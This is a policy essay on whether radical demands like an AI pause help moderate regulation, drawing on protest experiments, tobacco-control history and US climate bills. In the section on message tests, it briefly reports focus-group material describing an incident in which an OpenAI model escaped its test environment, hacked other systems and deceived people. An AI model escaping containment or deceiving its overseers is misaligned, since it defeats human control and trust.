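Most people who campaign for an AI pause make a radical demand but use conventional tactics, such as open letters, essays and meetings with legislators. If Simpson and colleagues' results apply to them, their demand won't make moderate AI safety groups more popular or hurt them. The experiments don't support the fear of some advocates in Berkeley and Washington that talk of a pause would discredit everyone. But the demand may make the campaigners themselves less popular.

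This seems to conflict with Simonovits, who found that extreme proposals help moderate ones. The results may differ because his respondents compared policies, while Simpson and colleagues' participants rated an organisation. The moderate climate group educated people, lobbied and held peaceful demonstrations, but it had no target date that participants could compare with the demand to end fossil fuels within a year. A proposed AI ban might therefore make a licensing bill look milder without helping the groups that promote the bill.

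The experiments may exaggerate the benefit of radical tactics. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues think makes contrast more likely. With more time in between, a bad impression of the first group might have spread to the second. Nobody in the experiments tried to link the two groups, whereas opponents of AI regulation would have an incentive to present the sponsor of a reporting bill as an ally of people who block roads.

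#### Where radical groups did harm

A larger experiment had the opposite result. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* reports a survey of 8,001 French adults, some of whom learned about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger reductions for more extreme protests. Support for a more moderate climate group did not increase.

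Other experiments fall between these two:

- Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in six experiments that extreme protests made people identify less with causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.
- Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruptive protests could turn people against the activists but did not reduce support for climate action.
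- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found that radicals increased support for moderates in a dispute over sustainable food at a British university. In an American campaign against fracking, they only made themselves less popular.

The French experiment deserves the most weight on whether radical tactics affect support for policies, because it was large and used a representative sample. In nearly all of these studies, disruptive groups lost support. Whether moderate groups benefit seems to depend on the country, the cause, or unidentified details of the experiment. An AI safety group that used disruption to help its moderate allies would very likely lose support and might not help them.

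#### Just Stop Oil

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, a 2024 journal article by Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, examines a real campaign. In November 2022, activists from the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week climbing the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopping traffic. Social Change Lab had heard about the plan beforehand, so it arranged for the pollster YouGov to survey the same 1,415 people before and after the protests.

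In its earlier write-up, Social Change Lab reported that the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

The link was weak. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support, and average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so the link can explain only about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in support. The rest may have come from other news, such as the COP27 climate summit, which took place at the same time. The summit might also explain the link itself, if people who follow the news closely heard more about both the summit and Just Stop Oil. The researchers doubt this, because people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies.

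Friends of the Earth gained a little support from the protests, but the policies it wants did not, which is the least encouraging result for advocates. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, although this could be chance. There were also signs of polarisation, with support falling among people who had not initially identified with Friends of the Earth and rising among those who had.

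#### Bill McKibben and divestment

The closest parallel to a demand for an AI pause is probably a campaign that the environmentalist Bill McKibben and his organisation 350.org launched in 2012. They wanted universities to sell their investments in fossil fuel companies, which McKibben called "Public Enemy Number One". The demand was radical, but the campaign mostly used ordinary student activism. It had little effect on the companies' share prices.

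Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman studied its effect on public debate using about 42,000 articles published in 300 newspapers between 2011 and 2015. They measured how central various people and ideas were to coverage of climate change. The centrality scores of traditionally liberal ideas rose by 97% on average, and that of a carbon tax rose by 134%, according to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*.

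These scores measure attention rather than approval, so even an article attacking a carbon tax could make the idea more central to the debate. Schifeling and Hoffman also had no similar country without a divestment campaign to use as a comparison, and President Obama was promoting new climate rules in the same years. Roberts (2017), in *The McKibben effect*, adds that the period studied was short and that the American debate was unusual because one of the two main parties rejected almost any climate policy.

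More extreme demands had less effect. Naomi Klein's 2014 book *This Changes Everything* blamed capitalism for climate change, but her argument barely affected the coverage. Schifeling and Hoffman suggest that investors could translate McKibben's demand into their own terms, such as the risk of owning oil reserves that nobody will be allowed to burn. They doubt that anyone could do the same with a call to end capitalism. By this reasoning, a demand to "pause until independent testers can show that the system is safe" has better prospects than "end AI", because a legislator can turn it into a testing requirement.

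### Getting used to what seems inevitable

Shortly before the 2000 presidential election, Kay, Jimenez and Jost gave 288 people different impressions of whether George W. Bush or Al Gore was likely to win (*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, 2002). The better a candidate's chances seemed, the more Democrats and Republicans liked him, whichever party he belonged to. The effect appeared only among people who cared about the outcome.

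The psychologist Kristin Laurin found something similar when policies took effect. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies, on a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Trump's first presidency. In each case, people focused more on the benefits of the change, and less on its drawbacks, in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. They had already expected the change and can't have learned much about its effects in a few days, so the shift seems to have happened simply because the change took effect.

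These results suggest another way a judgment of infeasibility could fulfil itself. If experts keep saying that a pause cannot pass, some people who would have wanted one may decide that it is not a good idea. Unlike the groups in the model of the two bills, they would then have no hidden preference for anyone to reveal. Claims that powerful AI is coming whatever governments do could likewise make people more content with it.

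Polls taken before a strong law passes may also underestimate how much people will like it afterwards. A senator who fears a backlash against licensing could reasonably expect some of the opposition to fade. But a disclosure law would also gain support after it passed, and voters who had grown comfortable with it might see less need for anything stronger. Laurin measured changes over days, so her studies can't show whether people would still approve of a law after years of living with its drawbacks.

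Bold demands don't necessarily make a policy look likely. News reports that a proposed ban faces "long odds" might even make people like it less. To benefit from this mechanism, campaigners would need visible progress, such as a committee vote or a law in one state.

### Tests of messages about AI

Some advocates of strong rules think talking about extinction is a poor way to win them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They admit that they are applying findings from other subjects and have no direct evidence that these biases affect how people respond to AI.

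In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on six themes to learn which would move people to do something like sign a petition or contact a representative. They showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and came last or second to last in most demographic groups.

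This method only ranks messages against each other, so the extinction messages might still have persuaded people, just less than the ones about jobs. Each theme had only three messages, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Nobody had to sign a petition. Most importantly for bold demands, the test compared reasons for worrying about AI, not policies. An advocate could cite jobs and children to support a pause, or extinction to support a reporting law.

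Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that the anger might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

The order of messages may matter as much as the theme. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on a dial. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing emerging dangers, then catastrophic ones, and only then proposing rules.

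In the first round, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the script described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious reports that this made catastrophic risks much more plausible to participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident.

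Focus groups are small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. It also changed other things between the rounds, such as replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanising. Still, the tests suggest that an event can make a supposedly extreme concern sound reasonable more easily than a famous name can. They are also consistent with the earlier ranking, since an argument that is a weak opening can still work later.

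Participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The rules included government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis, but not licensing, a pause or a ban. Conservatives were more open to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

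Researchers could test for contrast directly by showing some voters a licensing bill alone and others the same bill next to the Sanders–Casar ban. If support for licensing were higher in the second group, the ban would be making licensing more acceptable. Researchers could then repeat the test with an obvious argument from opponents added, that licensing is the first step towards the ban, to see whether support is still higher.

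### From public attitudes to laws

Bold demands mostly have small effects on attitudes, and a small change in opinion seldom decides whether a bill passes. Suppose a proposed ban raised support for licensing from 60% to 64%. Licensing would become somewhat more likely to pass, but it already had majority support, which Lax and Phillips's study of American states suggests is often not enough.

Few of these studies measured legislation. Haines counted donations, Schifeling and Hoffman analysed newspapers, and most of the others asked ordinary people what they thought. Legislators may react differently because they bargain with each other. A senator who dislikes all AI regulation might accept a testing bill to prevent a ban, without finding either more acceptable than before. The environmental official Russell Train once thanked the activist David Brower for this kind of help, saying Brower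 made it "so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable."

This works only if the senator thinks the ban has some chance of passing. A demand that everyone considers hopeless is no threat, and it may take sponsors, money and time away from the moderate bill. Showing that a radical demand helped to pass a moderate law would require evidence from the legislature, such as members who switched to supporting the moderate bill once something stronger looked possible.

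## Tobacco control: smoke-free laws and the 1997 settlement

Politicians told English health campaigners that a ban on smoking in all workplaces could not pass. The campaigners asked for one anyway and won it in 2006. In the United States, many campaigners rejected the deal negotiators reached with the tobacco companies in 1997 because the campaigners wanted something stronger, and Congress passed no legislation.

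### England's smoking ban

British governments had long relied on voluntary agreements. Under a 1999 code, a pub could comply by putting up a window sticker stating that it allowed smoking. Health groups had asked for a code of practice on smoking at work with exemptions for the hospitality trade, but by 2003 they had failed to get even that. They then began campaigning for a law to cover every workplace.

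The charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) led the campaign for a smoke-free law. Its public affairs manager, Willmore, recalls in *Inside Track* that in about 2002 politicians and civil servants said such a law was "not politically possible". A year or so later, officials of the governing Labour Party called it "an extremist solution".

In November 2004 the government proposed a partial smoking ban, exempting private clubs and pubs that didn't serve food. It defended the exemptions with opinion surveys, quoted in *A 'Multiple Lenses' Approach to Policy Change* (Cairney, 2007). About 56% of people wanted some restrictions on smoking in pubs, but only 20% chose a complete ban when offered several options.

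So it was mainly ministers who asked for less because they thought a full ban was too unpopular. Health groups did not follow them. On the day the plan came out, the head of the country's largest cancer charity called it "a huge missed opportunity" (Cancer Research UK, *Cancer chief laments government's failure to back total smoking ban*, 2004).

#### What changed before the vote

Ireland banned smoking in enclosed workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. Inspectors found that 97% of premises complied, according to the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Commons Health Committee's First Report* (2006). Health groups arranged trips to Dublin for journalists and politicians, and Willmore says many changed their minds there. In ASH's *Celebrating 20 Years Since Parliament Voted to Introduce Indoor Smokefree Legislation* (2026), Kevin Barron, the Labour MP who chaired the Health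 Committee, remembers finding Dublin's bar district still booming.

Campaigners also published their own polls. In December 2005, a YouGov survey for ASH and Cancer Research UK found that 71% of people in England would support making all workplaces smoke-free, including all pubs and restaurants. Much of the difference between 20% and 71% probably comes from the different questions asked, since people who prefer a partial ban may still accept a full one. But support for restrictions in pubs also rose, from 50% in 2000 to 65% in 2004, according to official surveys that Cairney cites.

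The Health Committee called the government's claims about public opinion misleading. The government replied that it had considered seven polls and surveys and that support had grown quickly since. The government's reading of public opinion in 2004 may have been defensible, but it was a poor guide to what voters would accept two years later.

Campaigners also split the pub trade from the tobacco industry. According to Willmore, ASH arranged for a Labour councillor to suggest letting councils ban smoking locally, which Labour welcomed as a modest compromise. ASH then taunted the pub trade bodies with the prospect of different rules in every town, and they replied that they would prefer a national law. The proposal for local bans made a national ban more likely, although ASH never meant to settle for local bans.

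The exemption for clubs later gave pubs another reason to want a full ban, because they feared losing smokers to the clubs. The Independent's *Clearing the air* reported that the British Beer and Pub Association ended up lobbying MPs alongside ASH.

None of this persuaded the Cabinet. John Reid had opposed a full ban as health secretary, and after moving to another department he helped defeat a compromise that would have exempted only clubs. But Labour MPs had been rebelling on other issues, and Barron had lined up many who wanted a full ban. In November 2005, he and a colleague persuaded Prime Minister Tony Blair to allow a free vote, in which parties let MPs vote as they like. Blair's spokesman partly attributed the decision to a shift in the public mood, according to Downing Street Says' *Smoking* (2006). On 14 February 2006, MPs passed the full ban by a majority of 200.

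#### Whether pessimism could have stopped it

Cairney, a political scientist who interviewed MPs, officials and campaigners, concludes that without the free vote, Labour discipline and Conservative opposition would have produced the partial ban. Public support was not enough on its own. Party discipline was a real obstacle, but Blair could remove it, and he did after campaigners gave him reasons to. He would have had fewer reasons if they had accepted what they heard in 2002.

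Willmore had an interest in making the campaign look clever, but he wrote before the vote and correctly predicted that the exemptions would be removed. Snowdon (2025), a critic of the campaign, also thinks the outcome was "far from inevitable". In *Four Types of Killjoy*, published by the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, he argues that ASH could win only once politicians believed a ban would be popular. However, he relies partly on the campaigners' recollections, so his account is not fully independent.

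Officials at the Department of Health gave Cairney a different account. They said the government had always meant to move in steps, trying voluntary measures first and legislating where those failed, without getting ahead of public opinion. It planned to leave pubs and clubs until last. If the officials were right, a campaign that accepted the partial ban might have delayed the full ban by some years without preventing it.

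Events in Australia give this some support. New South Wales banned smoking in restaurants in 2000 and dealt with bars and clubs later. According to *Political dynamics promoting the incremental regulation of secondhand smoke*, its rule that all fully enclosed rooms must be smoke-free was due to start in July 2007. England's ban took effect that same month. The slower approach in New South Wales had led to nearly the same result, although its law still had gaps that the industry had lobbied for.

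#### After the ban

Personnel Today's *Smoke free Britain is a great success government claims* reported that 98% of the more than 275,000 English businesses inspected in the law's first three months complied, and that more smokers supported the law (47%) than opposed it (37%). The Centre for Public Impact's *Smoking ban in the United Kingdom* (2019) reports that overall support rose from 78% in 2007 to 83% in 2017. Support was already rising before the law, so the law may not have caused the increase, but the increase fits Laurin's finding that people view policies more favorably once they take effect.

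Some of the fears may have been justified. Almost 7,000 of about 56,000 British pubs closed between 2007 and 2015, though the financial crisis and changing attitudes to drinking could also explain the closures.

### The American deal of 1997

In June 1997, American states and lawyers suing the tobacco companies announced a settlement with them. The companies would accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and limits on advertising. In return, they wanted some protection from lawsuits, which only Congress could grant.

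Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids represented health groups in the talks. He saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to win reforms from companies that had always fought them, according to Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001), a review of Michael Pertschuk's book *Smoke in Their Eyes*. Other campaigners picketed his office with posters accusing him of selling out.

His critics disagreed among themselves about what they wanted. Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, thought the deal was an industry ploy. Glantz's camp expected Washington to weaken any real reform, preferred state and local action, and wanted the companies to go bankrupt. The former surgeon general C. Everett Koop and the former FDA head David Kessler wanted a federal law, but with tougher rules and higher tobacco taxes.

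Congress took up the deal in a bill sponsored by Senator John McCain. As the bill moved forward, it became more expensive for the companies and protected them less. The companies gave up their demand for broad immunity and asked instead for a yearly cap on their payouts. Eventually they withdrew their support, and the bill failed in the Senate in 1998. Later that year, they reached a narrower agreement with the states. It brought in a lot of money but only weak reforms, and the states spent most of the money on things like road repairs and budget gaps.

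#### Whether holding out lost a better deal

Pertschuk had chaired the Federal Trade Commission and helped get health warnings onto cigarette packs in the 1960s. He argues that the movement's leaders "blew the opportunity of a lifetime". According to Publishers Weekly, he concludes that they dealt the "killing blows" to McCain's bill. Pertschuk was a friend of Myers and wrote partly to vindicate him, but he also criticises Myers for not informing important health advocates early on, which added to their suspicion.

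Pertschuk is right only if the companies were willing to let something like the original deal become law. A campaigner who had fought the settlement doubted this in a reader's review of the book on ThriftBooks. The reviewer still thought the settlement's collapse was good for the movement, and suspected that the industry would have blocked McCain's bill even if it had offered some relief from lawsuits. This is one anonymous person's opinion, but the objection is serious, because if the companies would have killed any bill that hurt them, the campaigners who held out lost nothing by doing so.

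The companies' withdrawal fits both accounts. Campaigners may have demanded too much, or the industry may have had a veto that it would have used whatever they demanded. Internal company documents from 1997 and 1998 that set out the worst terms executives would accept could help to show which account is right.

Even after advocates held out, Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, without the legal protection the companies had wanted in 1997. Glantz's side can argue that this was a better bargain, and Pertschuk's side can point to the 11 years in between, when people kept taking up smoking under weaker rules.

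On the four test questions, this case is nearly the reverse of England's. Myers accepted a compromise because he judged that he could not win more, but this did not stop others from demanding more, and their demands may have caused the compromise to fail. The two-bill model does not fit here because there was only one bill in 1998, and strengthening it drove away companies whose support it may have needed.

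AI campaigners can reduce this risk by putting their strongest demands in a separate bill. The Sanders–Casar ban, for example, does not change the draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating. Adding a pause to that draft could make its Republican sponsors abandon it.

### Banning sales to a generation

Some governments have since tried to end smoking gradually by banning tobacco sales to anyone born after a certain date. New Zealand passed such a law in 2022, with support from several parties and 78% of the public. Neither major party campaigned to repeal it in the 2023 election. But according to the Institute for Government's *Smokefree generation*, the National Party then needed two smaller parties to form a government, and it agreed to drop the law as part of the deal before the sales ban had begun.

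New Zealand passed its law and later repealed it. Public opinion favored the law, but few voters seem to have cared enough to make repeal politically risky. A popular AI law could also be repealed if few voters care much about it.

Britain's version has lasted longer. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Conservative government introduced it, although many in his party disliked it. The King's Fund's *Inside Number 10 politics behind the smoking ban* reports that one of his advisers remembered how a free vote had helped the Conservatives avoid a split over smoking in 2006, and recommended another. The bill lapsed when Sunak called an election, but the new Labour government revived it, and it became law in April 2026 (Partridge 2026, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*).

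From 1 January 2027, it will be illegal for shops to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024), so the ban has not yet been tested in practice. More Conservative MPs voted against the law than for it in its last Commons vote in 2025, and Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, also opposes it, so a change of government could put it at risk.

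### What carries over to AI

The English campaigners had stronger evidence than people who warn of AI catastrophe. A government scientific committee concluded in 1998 that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer and heart disease, and confirmed this in 2004. No one can measure the risk of losing control of AI in the same way. But good evidence was not enough, since the government responded to the 1998 findings with the voluntary code and its stickers.

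The English campaigners could also point to Ireland's smoking ban. It protected Irish bar staff whatever England did, and visitors could see within months whether pubs obeyed it. A state can test an AI disclosure or audit law in much the same way. A pause in AI development is harder to test, because a country that paused alone would still face risks from models built elsewhere, and nobody could see a catastrophe it had prevented.

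Tobacco companies were also weaker opponents than AI companies are likely to be. Internal documents had ruined their reputation by the end of the 1990s, and ASH estimates that British tobacco jobs fell from 40,000 in 1979 to 11,000 in 2003. The AI industry is growing, and more voters in Verasight's survey assigned the main responsibility for AI safety to AI companies than to the government.

The smoking campaign also set a precedent for advocates who leave their main reason unsaid. Willmore admits that the health lobby chiefly wanted smokers to quit, but argued for the ban on the grounds of bar workers' safety because liberal principles allow people to harm themselves. A House of Lords committee suspected this and called the ban disproportionate, according to the Morning Advertiser's *Smoke ban an over-reaction says Parliamentary report* (2006). Snowdon adds that ASH, which once stated on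 its website that it did not want tobacco banned, now supports the generational ban. Opponents of a modest AI law could cite this history to warn that its supporters will soon ask for more.

The threat of a patchwork of local rules may also be less likely to produce strict national regulation for AI. English pubs preferred one national rule and got a strict one. AI companies might prefer a single rule to many state laws, but the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws would have spared them those laws without setting any national safety standard.

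## Climate policy: the 2010 cap-and-trade defeat and what followed

Unlike ASH, which demanded a law that politicians called impossible, the largest American environmental groups negotiated a bill that they thought could pass, on terms that big companies would accept, but it still failed. The bill would have created a national *cap and trade* system, in which the government limits total emissions, lowers the limit over time, and issues only as many permits as the limit allows. Companies need permits to cover their emissions, and those that can cut emissions cheaply can sell spare permits to those that can't.

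### A bill designed to pass

Cap and trade had won Republican support before. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush and Congress used it to cut the power-plant pollution that causes acid rain, and emissions fell further than projected at a lower cost than expected. An energy tax failed in Congress in 1993. Joe Romm, a climate blogger, wrote in Grist that campaigners learned from that defeat not to push a tax and not to try to pass anything without business support.

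So what they judged infeasible shaped what they asked for, but some also liked cap and trade for its own sake. Fred Krupp, the head of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), had argued for market-based rules since 1986, and EDF still preferred cap and trade to a carbon tax in 2012.

In 2007, EDF and other large groups joined more than two dozen chief executives in the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). Skocpol (2013) reports in *Naming the Problem* that members paid $100,000 a year and negotiated the details of a law, including how many free permits each industry would get. They published their blueprint in January 2009, just before Barack Obama took office.

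The House bill that followed, known as Waxman–Markey after its sponsors, was ambitious about emissions. It would eventually have covered 85% of the sectors that emit greenhouse gases and required them to cut emissions to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83% below by 2050 (Meng 2016, *Using a Free Permit Rule to Forecast the Marginal Abatement Cost*). The compromise was mostly over who would pay. For example, energy-intensive manufacturers facing foreign competition would have received free permits until the 2030s.

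On 26 June 2009 the House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 477*. Neither chamber had passed an economy-wide limit on emissions before.

Many observers expected the Senate to follow. IDEAcarbon's *Carbonfirst USA Climate Policy Market Insights* (2009) predicted that the Senate would pass a bill in early to mid-2010. In July 2009, traders on the prediction market Intrade put the chance of a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010 at 50%, according to Legal Planet's *Cap-and-Trade* (2009).

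Three senators, including one Republican, Lindsey Graham, tried to write a version that could get the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, and they included more offshore drilling to attract support. Graham left the talks in April 2010, around the time the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, and the spill made the drilling provisions a liability, according to a summary of Lizza's *As the World Burns* (2010). On 22 July, Senate leader Harry Reid gave up on the bill after meeting the 59 Democrats. John Kerry, its lead sponsor, said not one Republican supported it (MPR News, *Senate Dems abandon comprehensive energy bill*, 2010).

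### Skocpol's diagnosis

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, blamed the defeat on the planners' view of how Congress works. They thought that if environmental groups and companies agreed on a bill, Republicans would follow the companies. But the companies could bargain for good terms inside USCAP while their trade associations lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups had no similar alternative, so they kept making concessions.

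The planners of the cap-and-trade campaign also misread the Republican party. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress on their environmental votes. The gap between the parties' average scores grew from 29 points out of 100 in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010, and by the mid-2000s Republicans were voting against the League's position nearly 90% of the time. Environmentalists compiled these scores themselves, but the planners still counted on a few friendly Republicans, especially John McCain, who had sponsored climate bills in 2003 and 2005. In 2010 McCain faced a primary challenger from the right. By then about 900 local groups of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, were meeting regularly, and its supporters were helping to defeat Republicans who compromised.

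Finally, the planners did not build a broad base of public support. In advertisements that cost tens of millions of dollars, they promoted clean energy and jobs but said little about the bill. Shortly before the House vote, only 24% of people polled by Rasmussen said they knew what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and said it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year.

Skocpol contrasts this with Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and local groups that spent $47 million campaigning for Obama's health law. It asked for a public insurance plan open to people buying their own coverage, which was more than most insiders thought they could get. When that demand failed, the coalition kept pressing Democrats to pass the rest. Skocpol thinks this pressure helped save the law after Republicans won a Senate seat in Massachusetts in January 2010.

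The comparison is uneven, however, because the health law passed the Senate without Republican votes. The climate bill needed Republicans to replace Democrats from coal and oil states, who were always going to oppose a carbon cap. A coalition of unions and consumer groups would probably have had little influence over a Republican who feared a primary challenge.

Eric Pooley, who wrote a book about the campaign and then joined EDF, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that USCAP was the main reason the bill passed the House. By his account, campaigners also sought allies among unions, veterans and faith groups, but those alliances stayed weak, and a real grassroots movement would have taken years they didn't have. Pooley was defending his employer, but Skocpol also found it surprising that the bill passed the House. If both are right, the insider strategy did better than one should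 have expected but still fell well short.

### Whether a bolder bill would have done better

In December 2009, Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins offered an alternative bill that would have sold all the permits and returned most of the money to the public in equal shares, about $1,100 a year for a family of four. Skocpol favors this approach for the future because voters could understand it and would see a benefit. The Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post-mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide-the-price* (2013) likewise blames the campaign for concealing the cost of carbon.

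USCAP's leaders dismissed the Cantwell–Collins bill as a diversion, so asking for a compromise may have made a stronger policy less likely. The effect was probably small, since Skocpol herself says the bill was not a realistic option at the time and had no large coalition behind it. Romm doubted the bill could have won even a majority of Democrats, because business would have opposed it.

The filibuster is the obstacle most likely to have stopped any bold bill. Democrats could have avoided it through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by a simple majority. Romm calls the failure to use it the biggest strategic mistake of the campaign. He cites Pooley's book, which describes a March 2009 meeting where Reid told Krupp and Jim Rogers, the head of the electricity company Duke Energy, that he might use reconciliation to get a strong bill. Rogers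 was alarmed because he was relying on the need for 60 votes to ensure that the bill would suit his company. According to a companion report to Skocpol's, Rogers and Krupp talked Reid out of it.

This is the closest the case comes to a self-fulfilling judgment. People who thought a climate law needed broad agreement helped preserve the rule that made broad agreement necessary, but they were not the only ones. On 1 April 2009 the Senate voted 67 to 31 to rule out reconciliation for cap and trade, with 26 Democrats in favor (Grist, 2009). That vote applied only to that year's budget, so Reid could have tried again in 2010.

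Even a simple majority might have been out of reach. About 17% of the House Democrats who voted on Waxman–Markey opposed it. If the same share of the 59 Senate Democrats had opposed a bill, 49 would have supported it, one short of the 50 needed for the vice president to break a tie. This estimate is rough, but coal and oil states have more weight in the Senate than in the House, and a bolder bill would probably have lost more of their senators.

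Senators were also wary of visible costs. The day before the reconciliation vote, they voted 89 to 8 for an amendment saying that climate legislation must not raise electricity or petrol prices. Breakthrough Institute's *Did the Senate Just Preemptively Kill Cap and Trade?* pointed out that a carbon cap works largely by raising the price of dirty energy. John Thune, one of the senators negotiating the AI draft in 2026, wrote the amendment. The vote was easy to cast, so it may exaggerate how many senators would have rejected a real bill over prices.

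The other common explanations would have affected a bolder bill in different ways:

- **The recession.** People worried more about jobs and less about the environment, which would have hurt any bill that raised energy prices. Skocpol doubts that this was decisive, because the health law passed in the same economy. Yearly payments might also have made a bolder bill easier to defend.
- **White House priorities.** Many campaigners thought that Obama doomed the bill by putting health care first. Skocpol replies that the climate bill moved faster in 2009 and that Obama helped to round up House votes for it. A bolder bill would have had the same competition for his attention, but he could have changed his priorities.
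- **Opposition spending.** Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for and against the bill, according to Meng, in *Political lobbying and climate policy*. Meng and the economist Ashwin Rode estimate that this cut its chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. A bill with fewer free permits would have given more companies a reason to fight it.

The lobbying estimate relies partly on prediction-market prices, which reflect traders' beliefs and may have been too optimistic. Companies that expected to gain from the bill outspent those that expected to lose, but their lobbying had less effect (EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*). So money alone would not have saved the bill.

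A bolder bill would probably also have failed in 2010, mainly because of the filibuster, united Republican opposition and reluctant Democrats from coal and oil states. More optimism among environmental groups would not have removed any of these obstacles, although an early decision to use reconciliation might have reduced the number of votes the bill needed.

### The Green New Deal

Young activists later made much larger demands. In November 2018, a week after Democrats won back the House, members of the Sunrise Movement occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the party's House leader, and the newly elected Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined them. In February 2019, she and Senator Ed Markey, a sponsor of the Waxman–Markey bill, introduced a resolution for a Green New Deal. It called for a ten-year national effort to meet all of the country's power demand from clean sources, and for guaranteed jobs,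 health care and housing, but did not mention a carbon price.

Congress never passed the resolution. Republicans forced a Senate vote on it, in which nobody voted in favour and most Democrats voted "present" in protest. The idea had polled well while it was unfamiliar, but it quickly became partisan. Surveys by Yale and George Mason universities found that support among registered Republicans fell from 64% to 44% between December 2018 and April 2019, as more of them heard about it.

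Sunrise had more success inside the Democratic Party. In 2019 Joe Biden proposed to spend $1.7 trillion on climate over ten years. After he won the presidential nomination in 2020, he set up a joint climate task force with Bernie Sanders, which included Ocasio-Cortez and Sunrise's director. Biden then proposed $2 trillion over four years and a deadline of 2035 for carbon-free electricity. This is good evidence that the activists gained influence, but the pandemic had also made huge spending plans more acceptable, which may explain part of the increase.

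### A law without a carbon price

Democrats held only 50 Senate seats in 2021 and 2022, so they needed the vote of Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state. An early version of their bill would have paid electricity companies that added clean power quickly and fined those that did not. Manchin rejected this plan and a carbon tax that some Democrats had suggested. The *Inflation Reduction Act*, which passed in August 2022, instead offered about $370 billion for clean energy and climate, much of it in tax credits. Its only direct charge on greenhouse gases was a fee on methane from oil and gas operations.

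The Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act through reconciliation by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. Every Republican voted against it, so the Green New Deal had not made subsidies look moderate to them. The experiments on climate protest don't settle whether the Green New Deal did so for Manchin.

The act's use of subsidies instead of a carbon price is easier to explain. Subsidies lower the price of clean energy, while a carbon price raises the price of dirty energy, and voters notice that increase much more easily than the cost of a tax credit. Reconciliation can't explain the choice, because it allows new taxes as well as new spending. Politicians often underestimate public support for climate taxes, so Manchin and others may have been too pessimistic about voters. But Manchin also had his state's coal industry to protect, and he doubted the policies himself.

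Bold demands and low visible costs could both have been necessary. The activists helped make climate a priority for Democrats, which it had arguably not been in 2009, and the subsidies let the most reluctant Democrat vote for a law. To separate their effects, a historian would need drafts and private messages from Biden's campaign and Manchin's office that show what each would have accepted without pressure from Sunrise.

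### Passing a law and keeping it

The act's supporters expected the subsidies to create political support for keeping them. Companies put much of their new investment in districts with Republican representatives, who would then have jobs to defend. Several of those representatives did ask their leaders to keep some of the credits.

In July 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to pass a tax and spending law that ended many of the clean energy tax credits early, again by 51 votes to 50 in the Senate. Only two House Republicans voted against it. The law ended the credits for buying electric cars that September and postponed the methane fee until 2034. Wind and solar projects had to start construction within a year or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries lasted longer, and the factories that companies had already built remained.

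The act was therefore only a partial success. Democrats passed it with a bare majority, and Republicans undid much of it within three years, also with a bare majority. That reversal makes the environmental groups' search for Republican votes in 2009 look more sensible, since a law with support from both parties might have lasted longer. But a carbon price would not necessarily have been safer, as Australia repealed its own in 2014, two years after it began.

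### Lessons for AI rules

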